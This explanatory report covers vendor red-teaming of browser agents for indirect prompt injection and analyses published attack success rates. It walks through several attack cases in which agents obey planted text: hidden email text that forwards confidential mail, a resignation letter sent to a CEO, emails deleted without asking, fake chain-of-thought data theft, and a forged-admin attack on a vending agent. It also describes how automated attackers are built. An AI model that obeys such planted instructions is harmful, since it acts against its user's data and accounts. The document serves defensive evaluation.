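# What company-run attack tests of browser agents can and cannot show about resistance to prompt injection

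## Browser agents, prompt injection and the reasons companies test for it

A browser agent is an AI system that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates in a browser for its user. The user describes a task, such as finding a flight or filling in a long form, in ordinary language. Software around the model, called the harness, sends it the current page, often as a screenshot. The model outputs an action, such as clicking a button, and the harness carries it out. The cycle repeats with the new page until the task ends or the agent needs something from the user.

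Prompt injection is an attack on this cycle. Someone plants instructions in a page, email or document that the agent will read, and the agent acts on them as though they came from its user. The companies that sell browser agents, or vendors, attack their own products to see how often this works, a practice called red-teaming. Some vendors publish the results as a percentage.

The danger grows with what the agent can reach. Microsoft's *Browse with Copilot* says that the agent in Edge can use the browser's cookies, the small files that keep a person logged in, to enter any permitted site where the user already has a session. It can also read the other tabs open in the window. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* recommends the extension for work in Gmail, Salesforce, LinkedIn and a company's internal tools. Vendors do restrict some access. Microsoft, for example, withholds saved passwords and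 wallet data from its agent, though an agent doesn't need the password to a mailbox that is already logged in.

### What is on sale in December 2026

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Perplexity all offer browser agents. The Claude in Chrome extension comes with every paid Anthropic plan, though Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* still labels it a beta in the Chrome browser. Google's agent in Chrome is called auto browse. McNeal (2026) reported in *Chrome's auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* that it was exclusive to the AI Pro and Ultra plans until early December, when Google extended it to the cheaper AI Plus plan in the United States and India. Microsoft is rolling out Browse with Copilot to Microsoft 365 Premium subscribers in the United States. Perplexity has its own browser, Comet. Cubbins (2026) reported in *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers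 another huge reason* that in September the company began requiring what it calls Computer credits for the agent to control the browser.

OpenAI's case is less tidy. The company launched ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with an agent inside it, in October 2025 with OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025). Less than a year later it announced, in OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, that Atlas would stop working on August 9, 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that the browser has gone and gets no more updates. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, called the closure a reshuffle more than a retreat, and that seems right, because the agent survives in three other places:

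- a browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app, which keeps its own cookies and logins, as OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains;
- the Chrome extension, which works in the user's everyday browser with its existing logins;
- a cloud browser on OpenAI's computers, which OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* offers on paid plans other than Go.

The cloud browser has been able to sign in to websites since August 25, and it stays signed in afterwards. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* points out that the cookie the browser keeps is enough to enter an account without the password or the second factor. These changes matter for reading test results because OpenAI's December 2025 account of its attack testing concerns Atlas, which nobody can use now, and its successors hold different logins and ask for permission in different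 ways.

### Why a page can give orders

A language model receives its input as a single stream of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The stream includes the vendor's standing instructions, the user's request and the text of a web page, and the model continues it one token at a time. Vendors can label the parts, but the labels are also input. The model has learned to give them weight, but no mechanism enforces them.

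Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that it never runs the data as a command. Nobody has found an equivalent for language models. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* says that existing defenses overlay the concepts of command and data on "a technology that inherently does not distinguish between the two." An NCSC official quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* concluded that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated.

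The NCSC prefers to describe the model as a "confusable deputy", a program that an outsider can trick into using its legitimate powers on the outsider's behalf. Engineers can fix ordinary confused deputies, but The Record notes that the traditional fixes do not apply to language models. A browser agent has unusually broad powers, since it can do most of what its user can do online. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido Security, told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, that traditional browsers treat the web as untrusted by default, while agentic browsers display web content and also let it shape their behavior.

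Anthropic gives an example that shows the whole sequence.

1. A user asks the agent to go through recent email and draft replies to any meeting requests.
2. The agent opens the messages in turn. One looks like a routine business inquiry, but its sender has added further text in white on a white background.
3. The user would see blank space there. The agent processes the text all the same.
4. The hidden text tells the agent to forward every email containing the word "confidential" to an outside address, and to do so before drafting the replies.
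5. If the model accepts this as part of its job, the agent finds the matching messages, forwards them, and goes back to the meeting requests.

The user gets the drafts they asked for. The attacker needed only the email address of someone whose agent reads their mail, not a password or a flaw in the browser. The mail service treats the forwarding as the account holder's own action.

OpenAI's automated attacker found an exploit against Atlas that was easier to notice than Anthropic's example, in which nothing visibly goes wrong. A planted email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive, and the agent did so when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. The agent never wrote the reply, which gives the user a clue that something went wrong.

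Both are cases of *indirect* prompt injection, in which the hostile instructions arrive inside content that the agent reads. In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing to the model, who tries to get it to break its vendor's rules. The user of a browser agent is normally the victim of an indirect attack and doesn't know it is happening. Attackers don't need their own website, since Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, lists user reviews and third-party content embedded in a page among the places where injections can appear. Parker calls indirect prompt injection the primary new threat to all agentic browsers. From here on, "prompt injection" without an adjective means the indirect kind.

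### The usual layers of defense

Training is the first defense. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning, showing Claude injections inside simulated web pages and rewarding it for recognizing them and refusing to comply. Google trains Gemini on known attacks and adds "spotlighting," which steers the model toward following the user's and the system's instructions rather than any on the page. In the email example, training should lead the model to ignore the instructions in the white text and carry on with the replies. Training gives the model a strong tendency to resist injections, but an attack unlike anything in the training material may still get through.

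One or more additional models can screen incoming content. These detectors are classifiers, programs that sort inputs into suspicious and harmless. Anthropic scans all untrusted content that enters Claude's working text, looking for hidden text, doctored images and deceptive buttons. Chrome's classifier runs alongside the main model and blocks actions that stem from content it has flagged. White-on-white text should be easy to detect. A visible, polite request to copy in a colleague is much harder, because honest people often write such requests and a detector that blocked them all would make the agent useless. Parker concedes that Google's classifier cannot flag everything.

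Other checks examine the actions an agent proposes, regardless of what it has read. Google's "User Alignment Critic" is a separate model that approves or vetoes each action based on whether it serves the user's stated goal. If the user asked for a reply to a meeting request, for example, the critic should veto forwarding confidential mail to a stranger. Google gives the critic only a description of the action and none of the page's raw content, which shields it from the attacker's text but leaves it with less context. Anthropic also uses an automated check to screen each action before it runs, but this check has access to the latest screenshot, which gives it more context and perhaps more exposure to the attacker's text. Microsoft's *Considerations for Safe Agentic Browsing* (2025) describes a secondary model in Edge that checks for drift from the task and lets the user stop the action.

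The last layer is the user. OpenAI designs its cloud browser to ask before a booking, a payment or anything else that is hard to reverse, and Microsoft's agent asks for the user's attention before it sends an email. This works only if the agent asks and the user reads the question. Before its agent visits a site, Chrome checks a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, which is reliable for the sites on the list. For sending messages and similar steps, Parker writes more cautiously that the agent "will try to pause." Fewer interruptions are more convenient, and the side panel in Claude in Chrome now defaults to "Automatically approve," in which Claude screens its own actions and stops only when something looks unsafe. With that default, the user's chance to object in the email example depends on the previous layer.

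Vendors also limit which sites an agent can open. Such a fixed limit holds no matter how persuasive a page is, a guarantee the four layers above mostly lack.

### Why vendors attack their own agents

Each of these layers reduces the chance that an attack succeeds but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose that three automatic layers each miss one attack in ten. If their misses were independent, one attack in a thousand would get past all three. But an email worded like a normal office request may mislead the model, the detector and the action check for the same reason, and then the real figure would be much closer to one in ten. Nobody can tell which is the case from a diagram of the defenses, so someone has to plant attacks and count how many get through.

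OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to scams and social engineering and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'." OpenAI adds that the nature of the problem makes it hard to offer deterministic guarantees, which hold every time. Anthropic likewise says that no browser agent is immune.

Most of this testing helps engineers improve the product. When OpenAI finds a new class of successful attack, it trains the next version of the agent against it. Google's automated systems build malicious sites in a sealed-off environment, and Chrome's engineers use the attacks' success rate to see immediately whether a change has weakened the product. Publishing the results also serves people outside the company, and Anthropic says it publishes partly so that customers can make informed decisions about using the product.

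Eriksen told Nolan that red-teaming can catch obvious failures but does not change the underlying dynamic. He wants much clearer boundaries on what agents may do and whose instructions they should follow. That is a good argument against treating a test as a fix, but measurement is still needed because users choosing an agent today have to choose among products with this weakness.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. A tester first writes scenarios. Each consists of a user task, a place where the attacker can plant text, and a harmful goal: in the email example, drafting replies, an incoming message, and the forwarding of confidential mail. The attacker then gets a number of tries at each scenario. With invented numbers:

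- 20 scenarios with 10 attempts at each make 200 attempts.
- 6 attempts succeed, so the rate per attempt is 6 ÷ 200 = 3%.
- Those 6 successes fall in 4 different scenarios, so the rate per scenario is 4 ÷ 20 = 20%.

Both percentages are correct, and both are called the attack success rate. A reader who sees only "3%" might not realize that the attacker eventually succeeded in a fifth of the situations.

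On its current help page, Anthropic reports an attack success rate of less than 0.08% for Claude in Chrome, running Claude Opus 4.8, in internal tests that combine known effective techniques. The company also strongly advises users there not to let the agent manage financial accounts, handle legal documents or open work accounts that hold sensitive company data. These statements are compatible because the percentage describes attacks that Anthropic already knew how to make, and the company warns that new attacks may emerge that its evaluations did not cover. But both the low rate and the broad warning come from the company selling the product, so someone deciding whether to give the agent access to a work mailbox needs to know what conclusions a vendor's own tests support.

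## How companies build and run simulated attacks

To run a test, a vendor needs a copy of the agent that can't reach anyone's real accounts, a set of scenarios, an attacker to write the planted text, and a judge to decide whether the attack achieved its harmful goal. The judge may be a short program that checks whether a file left the machine, or another language model. The attacker matters most to anyone reading the result, because a vulnerable agent can appear resistant when the attacks are weak.

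The cheapest method is to have a program replay a fixed collection of old attacks against each new model. Companies also train their models on such collections. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) point out in *GPT-Red* that the collections are small, so a model can learn to resist the patterns in them and remain vulnerable to other attacks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have therefore all added attackers that adapt to what the target does.

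### OpenAI's attacker for Atlas

OpenAI was working on automated attackers before it had a browser. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) describe a method that generates a varied set of harmful goals, each with its own automatic test of success, and then finds attacks that achieve them. As far as they knew, theirs was the first published method for automating the search for indirect injections.

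The attacker that OpenAI built for Atlas, and described in December 2025, is a language model trained by reinforcement learning. It makes many attempts, and the training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. What distinguishes it from earlier systems is a rehearsal before each attack:

1. The attacker drafts an injection while reasoning about the scenario.
2. It sends the draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent as if the agent had come across that text during its task.
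3. The simulator returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
4. The attacker revises the draft in light of the record and runs the simulation again, usually several times.
5. It commits to a final version.

The record in step 3 is much more useful to the attacker than a verdict of "failed." For example, an agent might read a planted email and ignore it because the address in it belonged to a stranger. An attacker that learned only that the email had failed might rewrite all of it, but one that also saw the agent's reasoning could keep what worked and change the address.

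OpenAI chose reinforcement learning because serious harm in a browser usually takes many steps, and the attacker finds out only at the end whether it has succeeded. OpenAI says most earlier automated red-teaming had found simpler failures, such as getting an agent to output a particular string or make one unintended tool call. The new attacker could steer an agent through harmful workflows of tens or even hundreds of steps. It also found strategies absent from OpenAI's human red-teaming and outside reports.

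The resignation letter described earlier was one of the attacks it found. The attacker only planted an email, which was already in the inbox before the user asked for anything and was unrelated to the user's request. The agent found the email while doing the task and treated its instructions as authoritative.

OpenAI then put the exploit into what it calls a rapid response loop. When the attacker finds a new class of successful injection, engineers train an updated agent against it, giving priority to the attacks that currently work. They also search the records of successful attacks for weaknesses outside the model, such as in monitoring or the model's safety instructions. OpenAI can also imitate the techniques of real adversaries and add those attacks to the loop. One round of this process produced a retrained model, which OpenAI released to all Atlas users in December 2025.

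OpenAI did not report this attacker's success rate or the number of scenarios. Readers could see that the loop had found a serious attack and led to a new model, but not how often Atlas failed before or after the update.

### How GPT-Red learns to attack

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, applies the same idea on a far larger scale and to more than browsers. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5, then its best model, as an attacker, using about as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a production model. Wallace and colleagues call this the largest documented safety training run.

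GPT-Red, the attacker, and a group of defender models train against one another through self-play. In each round, the system picks a task, a defender, a place to plant the attack and a harmful goal, such as sending a secret key to an outside server. GPT-Red tests draft attacks on the defender and submits one. The system then inserts that attack at the chosen place, and the defender continues from there.

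GPT-Red earns a reward if its attack is valid and achieves the harmful goal. The defender earns a reward only if it both resists the attack and completes the user's original task. Without the second condition, a defender could score perfectly by refusing to do anything. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find new ones. In the training records, Wallace and colleagues saw the attacker's success rate drop each time the defenders learned to resist a strategy and recover when the attacker found another.

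Early experiments used a single defender, and the attacker often ended up repeating one narrow kind of attack. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses reduced this repetition. In one trial, researchers trained an attacker against nine models, then took the attacks that had beaten each model and tried them on the other eight. Many failed, which suggests that the attacker was looking for each model's particular weaknesses.

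GPT-Red could easily cheat if it were free to change anything, for example by rewriting the user's own request. So each environment has a threat model, a statement of what the attacker controls and what counts as success. GPT-Red may alter only one tool response or a set of unprivileged files, and never the user's standing instructions. The space it controls depends on the kind of task:

- When the defender browses by reading text, GPT-Red can edit the text of one website.
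- When the defender works from screenshots, as Atlas did, GPT-Red can change one region of the page that the researchers fixed beforehand, such as a banner advertisement or a block of user comments. It must submit its attack as an image.
- When the defender uses connected services, GPT-Red can edit the body of an email or the description of a calendar event.
- When the defender writes code, GPT-Red can edit selected files or the output of a tool.

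The threat model also determines what information GPT-Red can get. It usually receives the user's latest message and the original content of the space where it will place its attack. It can query the defender a limited number of times. It sometimes gets back the defender's full record, and often the probabilities the defender assigned to each token, which can show that a failed draft nearly worked. Programs and language models check that each attack follows the rules, and invalid attacks receive no reward.

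During training, GPT-Red began with crude commands to ignore previous instructions, then developed stranger methods, including the "fake chain-of-thought." Models like GPT-5.5 write out private reasoning before they act, and GPT-Red learned to plant text that imitates it. In one simulated case, it wrote a search result in the style of the defender's reasoning. The text cited a nonexistent company policy and concluded that the policy required the defender to run a certain command. The defender later referred to this reasoning as its own and ran the command, which sent out the simulated user's data.

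OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it sells but uses GPT-Red's attacks to train them. For GPT-5.6, GPT-Red generated injections across these environments, and OpenAI mixed them with the model's ordinary tasks. The researchers trained on the weaker half of one set of attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held back some sets of tasks and all of agentic coding. On these held-back tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks, depending on the test. OpenAI also reports a failure rate of 0.05% for GPT-5.6, but that figure is for GPT-Red's direct injections.

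OpenAI had already used weaker versions of GPT-Red in the same way for earlier models. Wallace and colleagues give GPT-5.2 as the first of these, whereas OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), gives GPT-5.3.

### How strong an attacker GPT-Red is

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers using scenarios from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. *Your AI agent can be compromised you'd never know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 red-teamers made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models in the competition, and that attackers succeeded against every model at least once. OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios internally, removed the human-written attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or goals. It succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human red-teamers.

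The test conditions explain some of this large gap. Wallace and colleagues also used GPT-5.5 as an attacker, without any special training for the task. When GPT-5.5 had to write a single attack without access to the target, it did about as well as the people. When it could test drafts on the target, it did much better, and GPT-Red did better still, so both testing drafts and training contributed to the gap. The size of the gap may also depend on how successes were counted. OpenAI's announcement reports shares of scenarios, but Wallace and colleagues compare average attack success rates. If the human figure is an average over individual attacks, people may eventually have broken more than 13% of the scenarios.

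A second test used a coding agent and ten data-theft tasks. GPT-Red could choose which tasks to try and apply what it learned from one to the next. Over three runs each, GPT-Red and the untrained GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy tasks, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept making progress. Training therefore helped mostly on the hard tasks, where testers need it.

The vending-machine test was closer to a real attack. Vendy, an agent made by Andon Labs, runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red's three goals were to cut the price of an expensive item to the minimum of $0.50, to get Vendy to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practiced on a simulation. It then attacked the live agent with a message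 containing forged data that made the message appear to come from a trusted administrator. It achieved all three goals.

This is good evidence that an attack developed in simulation can work on a live system, but weaker evidence about what an outsider could do. OpenAI accurately describes the case as a test with incomplete knowledge of the target, but the simulation closely mirrored the live system and let GPT-Red observe the simulated agent's tool calls. Most attackers would have to build their own replica or practice on the live system, where failed attempts might expose them.

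OpenAI says GPT-Red has had less training on images and on attacks that take several turns. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) describes it as weak in both areas and reports that OpenAI says human testers will keep covering them. The image weakness matters a lot for browser agents because many of them work from screenshots. A strong result for GPT-Red on text doesn't necessarily extend to attacks in images, such as a doctored advertisement.

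### Anthropic's several attackers

Anthropic uses a mix of attackers. For its browser agent, it has an internal attacker called "Best-of-N," which tries and combines many injection techniques already known to be effective. The name refers to making N attempts and keeping the most successful one. In the standard procedure the attempts are independent, so later ones don't build on the results of earlier ones. Anthropic describes its version as adaptive, however, so it should do more than replay a list of techniques.

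Wallace and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains from seeing the results of its earlier attempts. They had one language model, without further training, attack a GPT-5-series defender in two ways. In the first, it made separate attempts. In the second, it made the same number in sequence and could see the earlier results. The sequential attacker succeeded more often, and its lead grew with the number of attempts. The experiment used direct injections, but the sequential attacker did better because it could learn from its failures, which should also be true of attacks through web pages.

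The second attacker is Shade, an automated red-teaming tool made by an outside company, Gray Swan. Shade adapts its attacks to the model under test. Using an outside tool has an advantage because its makers did not build Anthropic's defenses and have no reason to share its assumptions about where those defenses are weak. Anthropic still decides which of its systems Shade attacks and what to publish.

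Anthropic also employs professional red-teamers and keeps a growing library of attacks. An injection that works once can go into the library and be used to test later models. Otherwise, the red-teamers' findings would benefit only the version they were attacking. But the growing library also makes results harder to compare over time. If next year's model faces a larger library, the attack success rate could stay flat even though the model has improved. A lower rate could mean only that the model has learned to resist the attacks already in the library.

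### Google's automated red-teaming

Google was early to describe publicly how it simulates attacks. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind (2025), explained that searching for prompt injection vulnerabilities by hand is slow and inefficient, particularly when models change quickly, and that it had built an automated system to probe Gemini's defenses continually. The main account, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), covers Gemini as an assistant that calls tools and reads a user's data, which is a broader case than a browser agent.

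Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes several search methods that Google uses, which assume different amounts of access to the target system. In Actor Critic, an attacking model rewrites its injection using probability scores from the target, so it can tell which failed attempts came closer to succeeding. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning, the attacker generates variations, drops the unpromising ones and continues from the rest. Google adapted this method from earlier research on getting models to produce forbidden content such as hate speech. In Google's version, the attacker sees only the text that the target generates, which is closer to an outsider's position.

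The results supported testing with adaptive attacks, which SecurityWeek reported had raised the success rate against Gemini 2.0's defenses in 16 of 24 cases. Google then used automated red-teaming to generate injections aimed at sensitive information, set them in realistic scenarios, and trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore them and carry on with the user's request. OpenAI later described essentially the same loop for Atlas.

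Google's process also still involves people. For Gemini in Workspace, its suite of office applications, Google has specialized teams simulate attacks, and it catalogs new attack methods found inside and outside the company. For Chrome, it also has the automated attack sites mentioned earlier.

Google's 2025 results concern models that are now well out of date. The safety report for its current generation, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), has a chapter on adversarial robustness, but it covers jailbreaks, which are attempts by a user to get forbidden help, in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. A model's resistance to a user who wants a weapon recipe is weak evidence of whether a product review can hijack it, so the chapter doesn't update the 2025 results.

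### Whether people or machines find better attacks

In November 2025 Anthropic wrote that human security researchers consistently outperform automated systems at discovering creative attacks. Eight months later OpenAI published figures that favored automated systems over people, 84% to 13%. The two companies were describing somewhat different abilities, so OpenAI's figures don't necessarily contradict Anthropic's claim.

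OpenAI's comparison fixed the task, the place for the injected text and the attack's goal in advance, so GPT-Red and the human attackers competed only on how effective an injection they could write. Dylan Hunn, one of GPT-Red's creators, told *MIT Technology Review*, as quoted by SiliconANGLE, that compared to a human it is "very, very good at finding exactly what will work." A creative human attacker might try something outside the set scenarios, such as using a field that the agent reads but nobody thought to include in the tests. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red did not consider.

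Automated attackers also show some creativity. Besides the new strategies that OpenAI reported for the Atlas attacker, an early version of GPT-Red came up with the fake chain-of-thought attack by itself. The attack was new to OpenAI, but Wallace and colleagues add that other researchers discovered it in concurrent work, so people could find it too.

Anthropic's statement is now out of date if it means that people generally write more successful attacks than automated systems do. No one has yet tested the rest of it by having human and automated attackers compete on a whole product, with each side choosing where to attack. Until someone does, a campaign that uses only one kind of attacker may miss attacks that the other would have found. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called OpenAI's results promising but thought that human expertise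 remained critical.

### The advantages of attacking from inside

A company's simulated attacker can use information that criminals and independent researchers do not have. The most valuable is probably the target agent's private reasoning. OpenAI does not disclose this reasoning to outside users, and it says that access to it gives its own attacker an advantage over outside ones. When an agent ignores a malicious page planted by an outsider, the outsider has to guess why.

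OpenAI also has white-box access, meaning that it can inspect the model's inner workings as well as its output. It knows how its other defenses work, so it can target their weak points. And it has computing power that few outsiders could afford, so it can search through many more attacks.

If a well-equipped insider searches hard and finds no attack, that is more reassuring than the same failure by an outsider. But an attack the insider does find might have taken ordinary criminals much longer to find, or they might never have found it. Both inferences depend on the attacker using its privileged access. GPT-Red receives the defender's full record only some of the time, and an attacker that recombines known techniques may not need any private information.

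The company's lead over outside attackers is also smaller than the cost of training GPT-Red suggests. GPT-5.5, a commercial model, roughly matched the human competitors without being trained to attack. An outsider who could get a comparable model to produce attacks would still need a copy of the target to practice on, but not GPT-Red or a data center.

### Finding an attack and checking the fix

The strongest conclusion a campaign can support is that a particular attack exists. One success that others can reproduce is enough, however artificial the search that led to it. For example, the resignation email shows that a message from a stranger could make that version of Atlas resign on its user's behalf, and later failed attempts would not disprove this.

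Someone still has to check a recorded success. When Wallace and colleagues reran the human competitors' attacks on GPT-5.6, the automatic judge recorded one success, but a person inspected it and found that the judge was wrong. An attack that succeeds against a bare model may also fail against the finished product. OpenAI's internal version of the competition left out the safeguards that surround the model in use, and Wallace and colleagues note that this makes the success rate higher than real attackers would achieve. That objection does not apply to the attack on Vendy, because its last step took place on the live system.

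A campaign can also show that a fix stops the attack. The tester replays the attack many times on the updated agent, since a model may resist an injection once and follow it on the next run. The tester must also check that the agent can still do its normal tasks. After training GPT-5.6, OpenAI tested the model's general abilities and its tendency to refuse legitimate requests, and found that the added resistance had not reduced its capabilities.

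It is harder to establish how far a fix extends beyond the exact text that prompted it. GPT-5.6 got a perfect score when the competition's attacks were rerun with that one grading error corrected, but people had written those attacks for earlier models. The fake chain-of-thought is a better guide because it is a family of attacks rather than a single message. Its direct form succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and succeeds less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, though an attacker who can make a few dozen attempts may still get through.

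## What companies have published about their browser agents

Anthropic has published attack success rates for its browser agent since August 2025, when it began a pilot of Claude in Chrome. No other vendor seems to have released a comparable series. Over the next thirteen months Anthropic changed the attacks, the safeguards and the model, sometimes all at once, so a lower rate doesn't always mean the product got safer.

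### From 23.6% to 1.4%

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) describes a pilot that gave 1,000 subscribers an early version of the browser extension. Before the pilot, Anthropic attacked the extension with 123 test cases representing 29 scenarios, and 23.6% of the attacks succeeded without the new safeguards. In one successful attack, Claude deleted the user's emails without asking after an email that imitated the user's employer told it to delete messages for "mailbox hygiene" and said no further confirmation was necessary.

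The new safeguards included better standing instructions and a block on some categories of site, such as financial services. Anthropic had also begun to test detectors for suspicious instructions. With the safeguards on, the rate fell to 11.2%. Both figures come from an autonomous mode in which the agent skips most requests for confirmation, so users who left confirmations on had some protection that the test did not measure. Anthropic did not publish how many attempts the attacker was allowed. Since 11.2% of 123 is not a whole number, Anthropic presumably ran some cases more than once or left some out.

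Anthropic also tested four types of attack that are specific to browsers. For example, an attacker can put text in invisible form fields, a page's address or its tab title. The safeguards cut the attack success rate on this "challenge" set from 35.7% to 0%. Anthropic had designed some of its safeguards for these attacks, so the result is good evidence that those safeguards worked but weak evidence about other attacks. Anthropic didn't report the size of the set, but it may have been small, since 5 successes in 14 attempts would give 35.7%.

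In November 2025, with the release of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic switched to the automated Best-of-N attacker and gave it 100 attempts at each scenario. Anthropic tested four models alone, with the pilot's safeguards, and with improved safeguards. The attacker succeeded in 8.0% of attempts against Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with the pilot's safeguards and 1.4% with the improved ones. Against the other three models, it succeeded in 12.0% to 13.8% of attempts without safeguards and 1.9% to 2.4% with the improved ones.

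The pilot's safeguards had cut the attack success rate by half in August, but against the new attacker they cut it by about a quarter at most, and by only a twentieth for Opus 4.5. The models and test cases were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they were an early sign that a safeguard's measured value depends heavily on the attacks used to test it.

Anthropic reported between about 2,200 and 3,200 attempts for each result, the equivalent of 22 to 32 environments at 100 attempts each. It gave only the success rate per attempt, so readers could not tell whether the successful attacks occurred in one or two environments or in most of them. Anthropic wrote that a 1% attack success rate was still a meaningful risk, but it judged the progress sufficient to open the extension to everyone on its Max plan.

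By early 2026 Anthropic was publishing much more detail in its system cards, the long reports it releases with major models. According to VentureBeat, the February card for Opus 4.6 separated results by number of attack attempts, by whether safeguards were on, and by surface, meaning the kind of software the agent works in. In one coding test, 200 attempts produced no successes. When Opus 4.6 operated a graphical desktop, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The coding result alone would have given readers a misleading picture of the model.

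### A harder test in May 2026

By the time Anthropic was ready to release Opus 4.8, the model's failure rate on the existing browser test was close to zero. A saturated test like this can't show whether the next model is better, so Anthropic built a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 describes the design:

1. Professional red-teamers looked for new attacks in web environments more complex than the old ones, adjusting their attempts to the responses of Opus 4.7, the previous model.
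2. Anthropic kept 129 of these environments and excluded them from the training of every model it tested.
3. Each model got an ordinary browsing task in each environment. The test software inserted the attack into a page that the model would later read or see in a screenshot.
4. A program inside the environment checked whether the attack had achieved its goal.
5. Anthropic repeated this 10 times per environment and counted only the attacks that the model actually viewed, because some models took routes through a site that never reached the planted text.

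Step 5 prevents a model from earning credit for getting lost. Step 4 avoids the kind of mistake that OpenAI's automatic judge made in its rerun of the Gray Swan competition, though a checker can also have errors. These are the results for models that reason privately before they act, a setting that Anthropic calls thinking:

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Environments broken, no safeguards | Attempts that succeeded, safeguards on | Environments broken, safeguards on |
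|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 50.7% | 76.0% | 23.6% | 46.5% |
| Opus 4.7 | 40.0% | 78.3% | 4.2% | 12.4% |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 62.8% | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| Mythos Preview | 5.9% | 14.0% | 2.4% | 6.2% |

An environment counts as broken if any of the 10 attempts succeeded. Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's most capable generally available model, failed almost a third of the time without safeguards. The attacks broke Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, in 60 of the 129 environments even with safeguards on.

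The safeguards cut the per-attempt rate by about 98% for Opus 4.8, but by only about half for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's main safeguard is a set of probes, which are lightweight detectors trained on the model's internal representations (the numbers it computes while it reads). When a probe detects a likely injection, the system warns the model to treat the content with suspicion. Anthropic doesn't explain why the safeguards helped one model more than the other, but it may be partly because a warning depends on the model to act on it.

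Thinking did not help Opus 4.8 either. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts with thinking on and 17.8% with it off. In Anthropic's coding test, however, thinking reduced the per-attempt success rate from 17.44% to 7.03%. A vendor could therefore change its headline attack success rate substantially by turning thinking on or off, a setting that many users never look at.

VentureBeat credited the Opus 4.8 card with separating its results by surface when others do not, and attributed the gap between the coding and browsing results to the surface. The difference in attackers probably also contributed, since the coding attacks came from Gray Swan's automated tool, Shade, and the browser attacks came from professional red-teamers.

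### What happened to the near-zero figures

Anthropic doesn't specify whether Opus 4.8's near-zero result on the old test included safeguards. If it did, the comparable result on the new test is 0.5%, which is also near zero, rather than the 31.5% measured without safeguards.

Opus 4.5 offers a better comparison. When Anthropic made Claude in Chrome generally available in August 2026, it ran this older model on the new test with the strongest safeguards available in November 2025. The figure published then was 1.4%. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports 16.7% on the new test, about twelve times as high.

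Two other things changed between these measurements, but neither seems able to explain the twelvefold increase. Thinking was off in the November run and on in the later one, but on the new test, turning it on never even doubled a model's unprotected rate. Anthropic also replaced the model that graded the attacks, because the old one was no longer available. The new grading procedure adds a manual review of successful attacks and produces fewer false positives, which should have lowered the rate.

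On the old test, the November safeguards cut the rate for Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%, stopping more than four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. On the new test, they cut it only from 17.6% to 16.7%. Without safeguards, the model was about twice as vulnerable on the new test, but the safeguards lost nearly all their effectiveness. They could evidently detect the techniques that Best-of-N was combining, but not most of what the professional red-teamers wrote.

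The 1.4% result showed that Claude had become much better at resisting a particular collection of known techniques in fairly simple environments. It did not show how likely a capable attacker was to fail. The new test doesn't establish how such an attacker would have done in November 2025 either, because the red-teamers were working on a later model. But their attacks also worked on Opus 4.5, even though they weren't written for it, and nothing suggests that a determined attacker would have needed until 2026 to think of similar ones.

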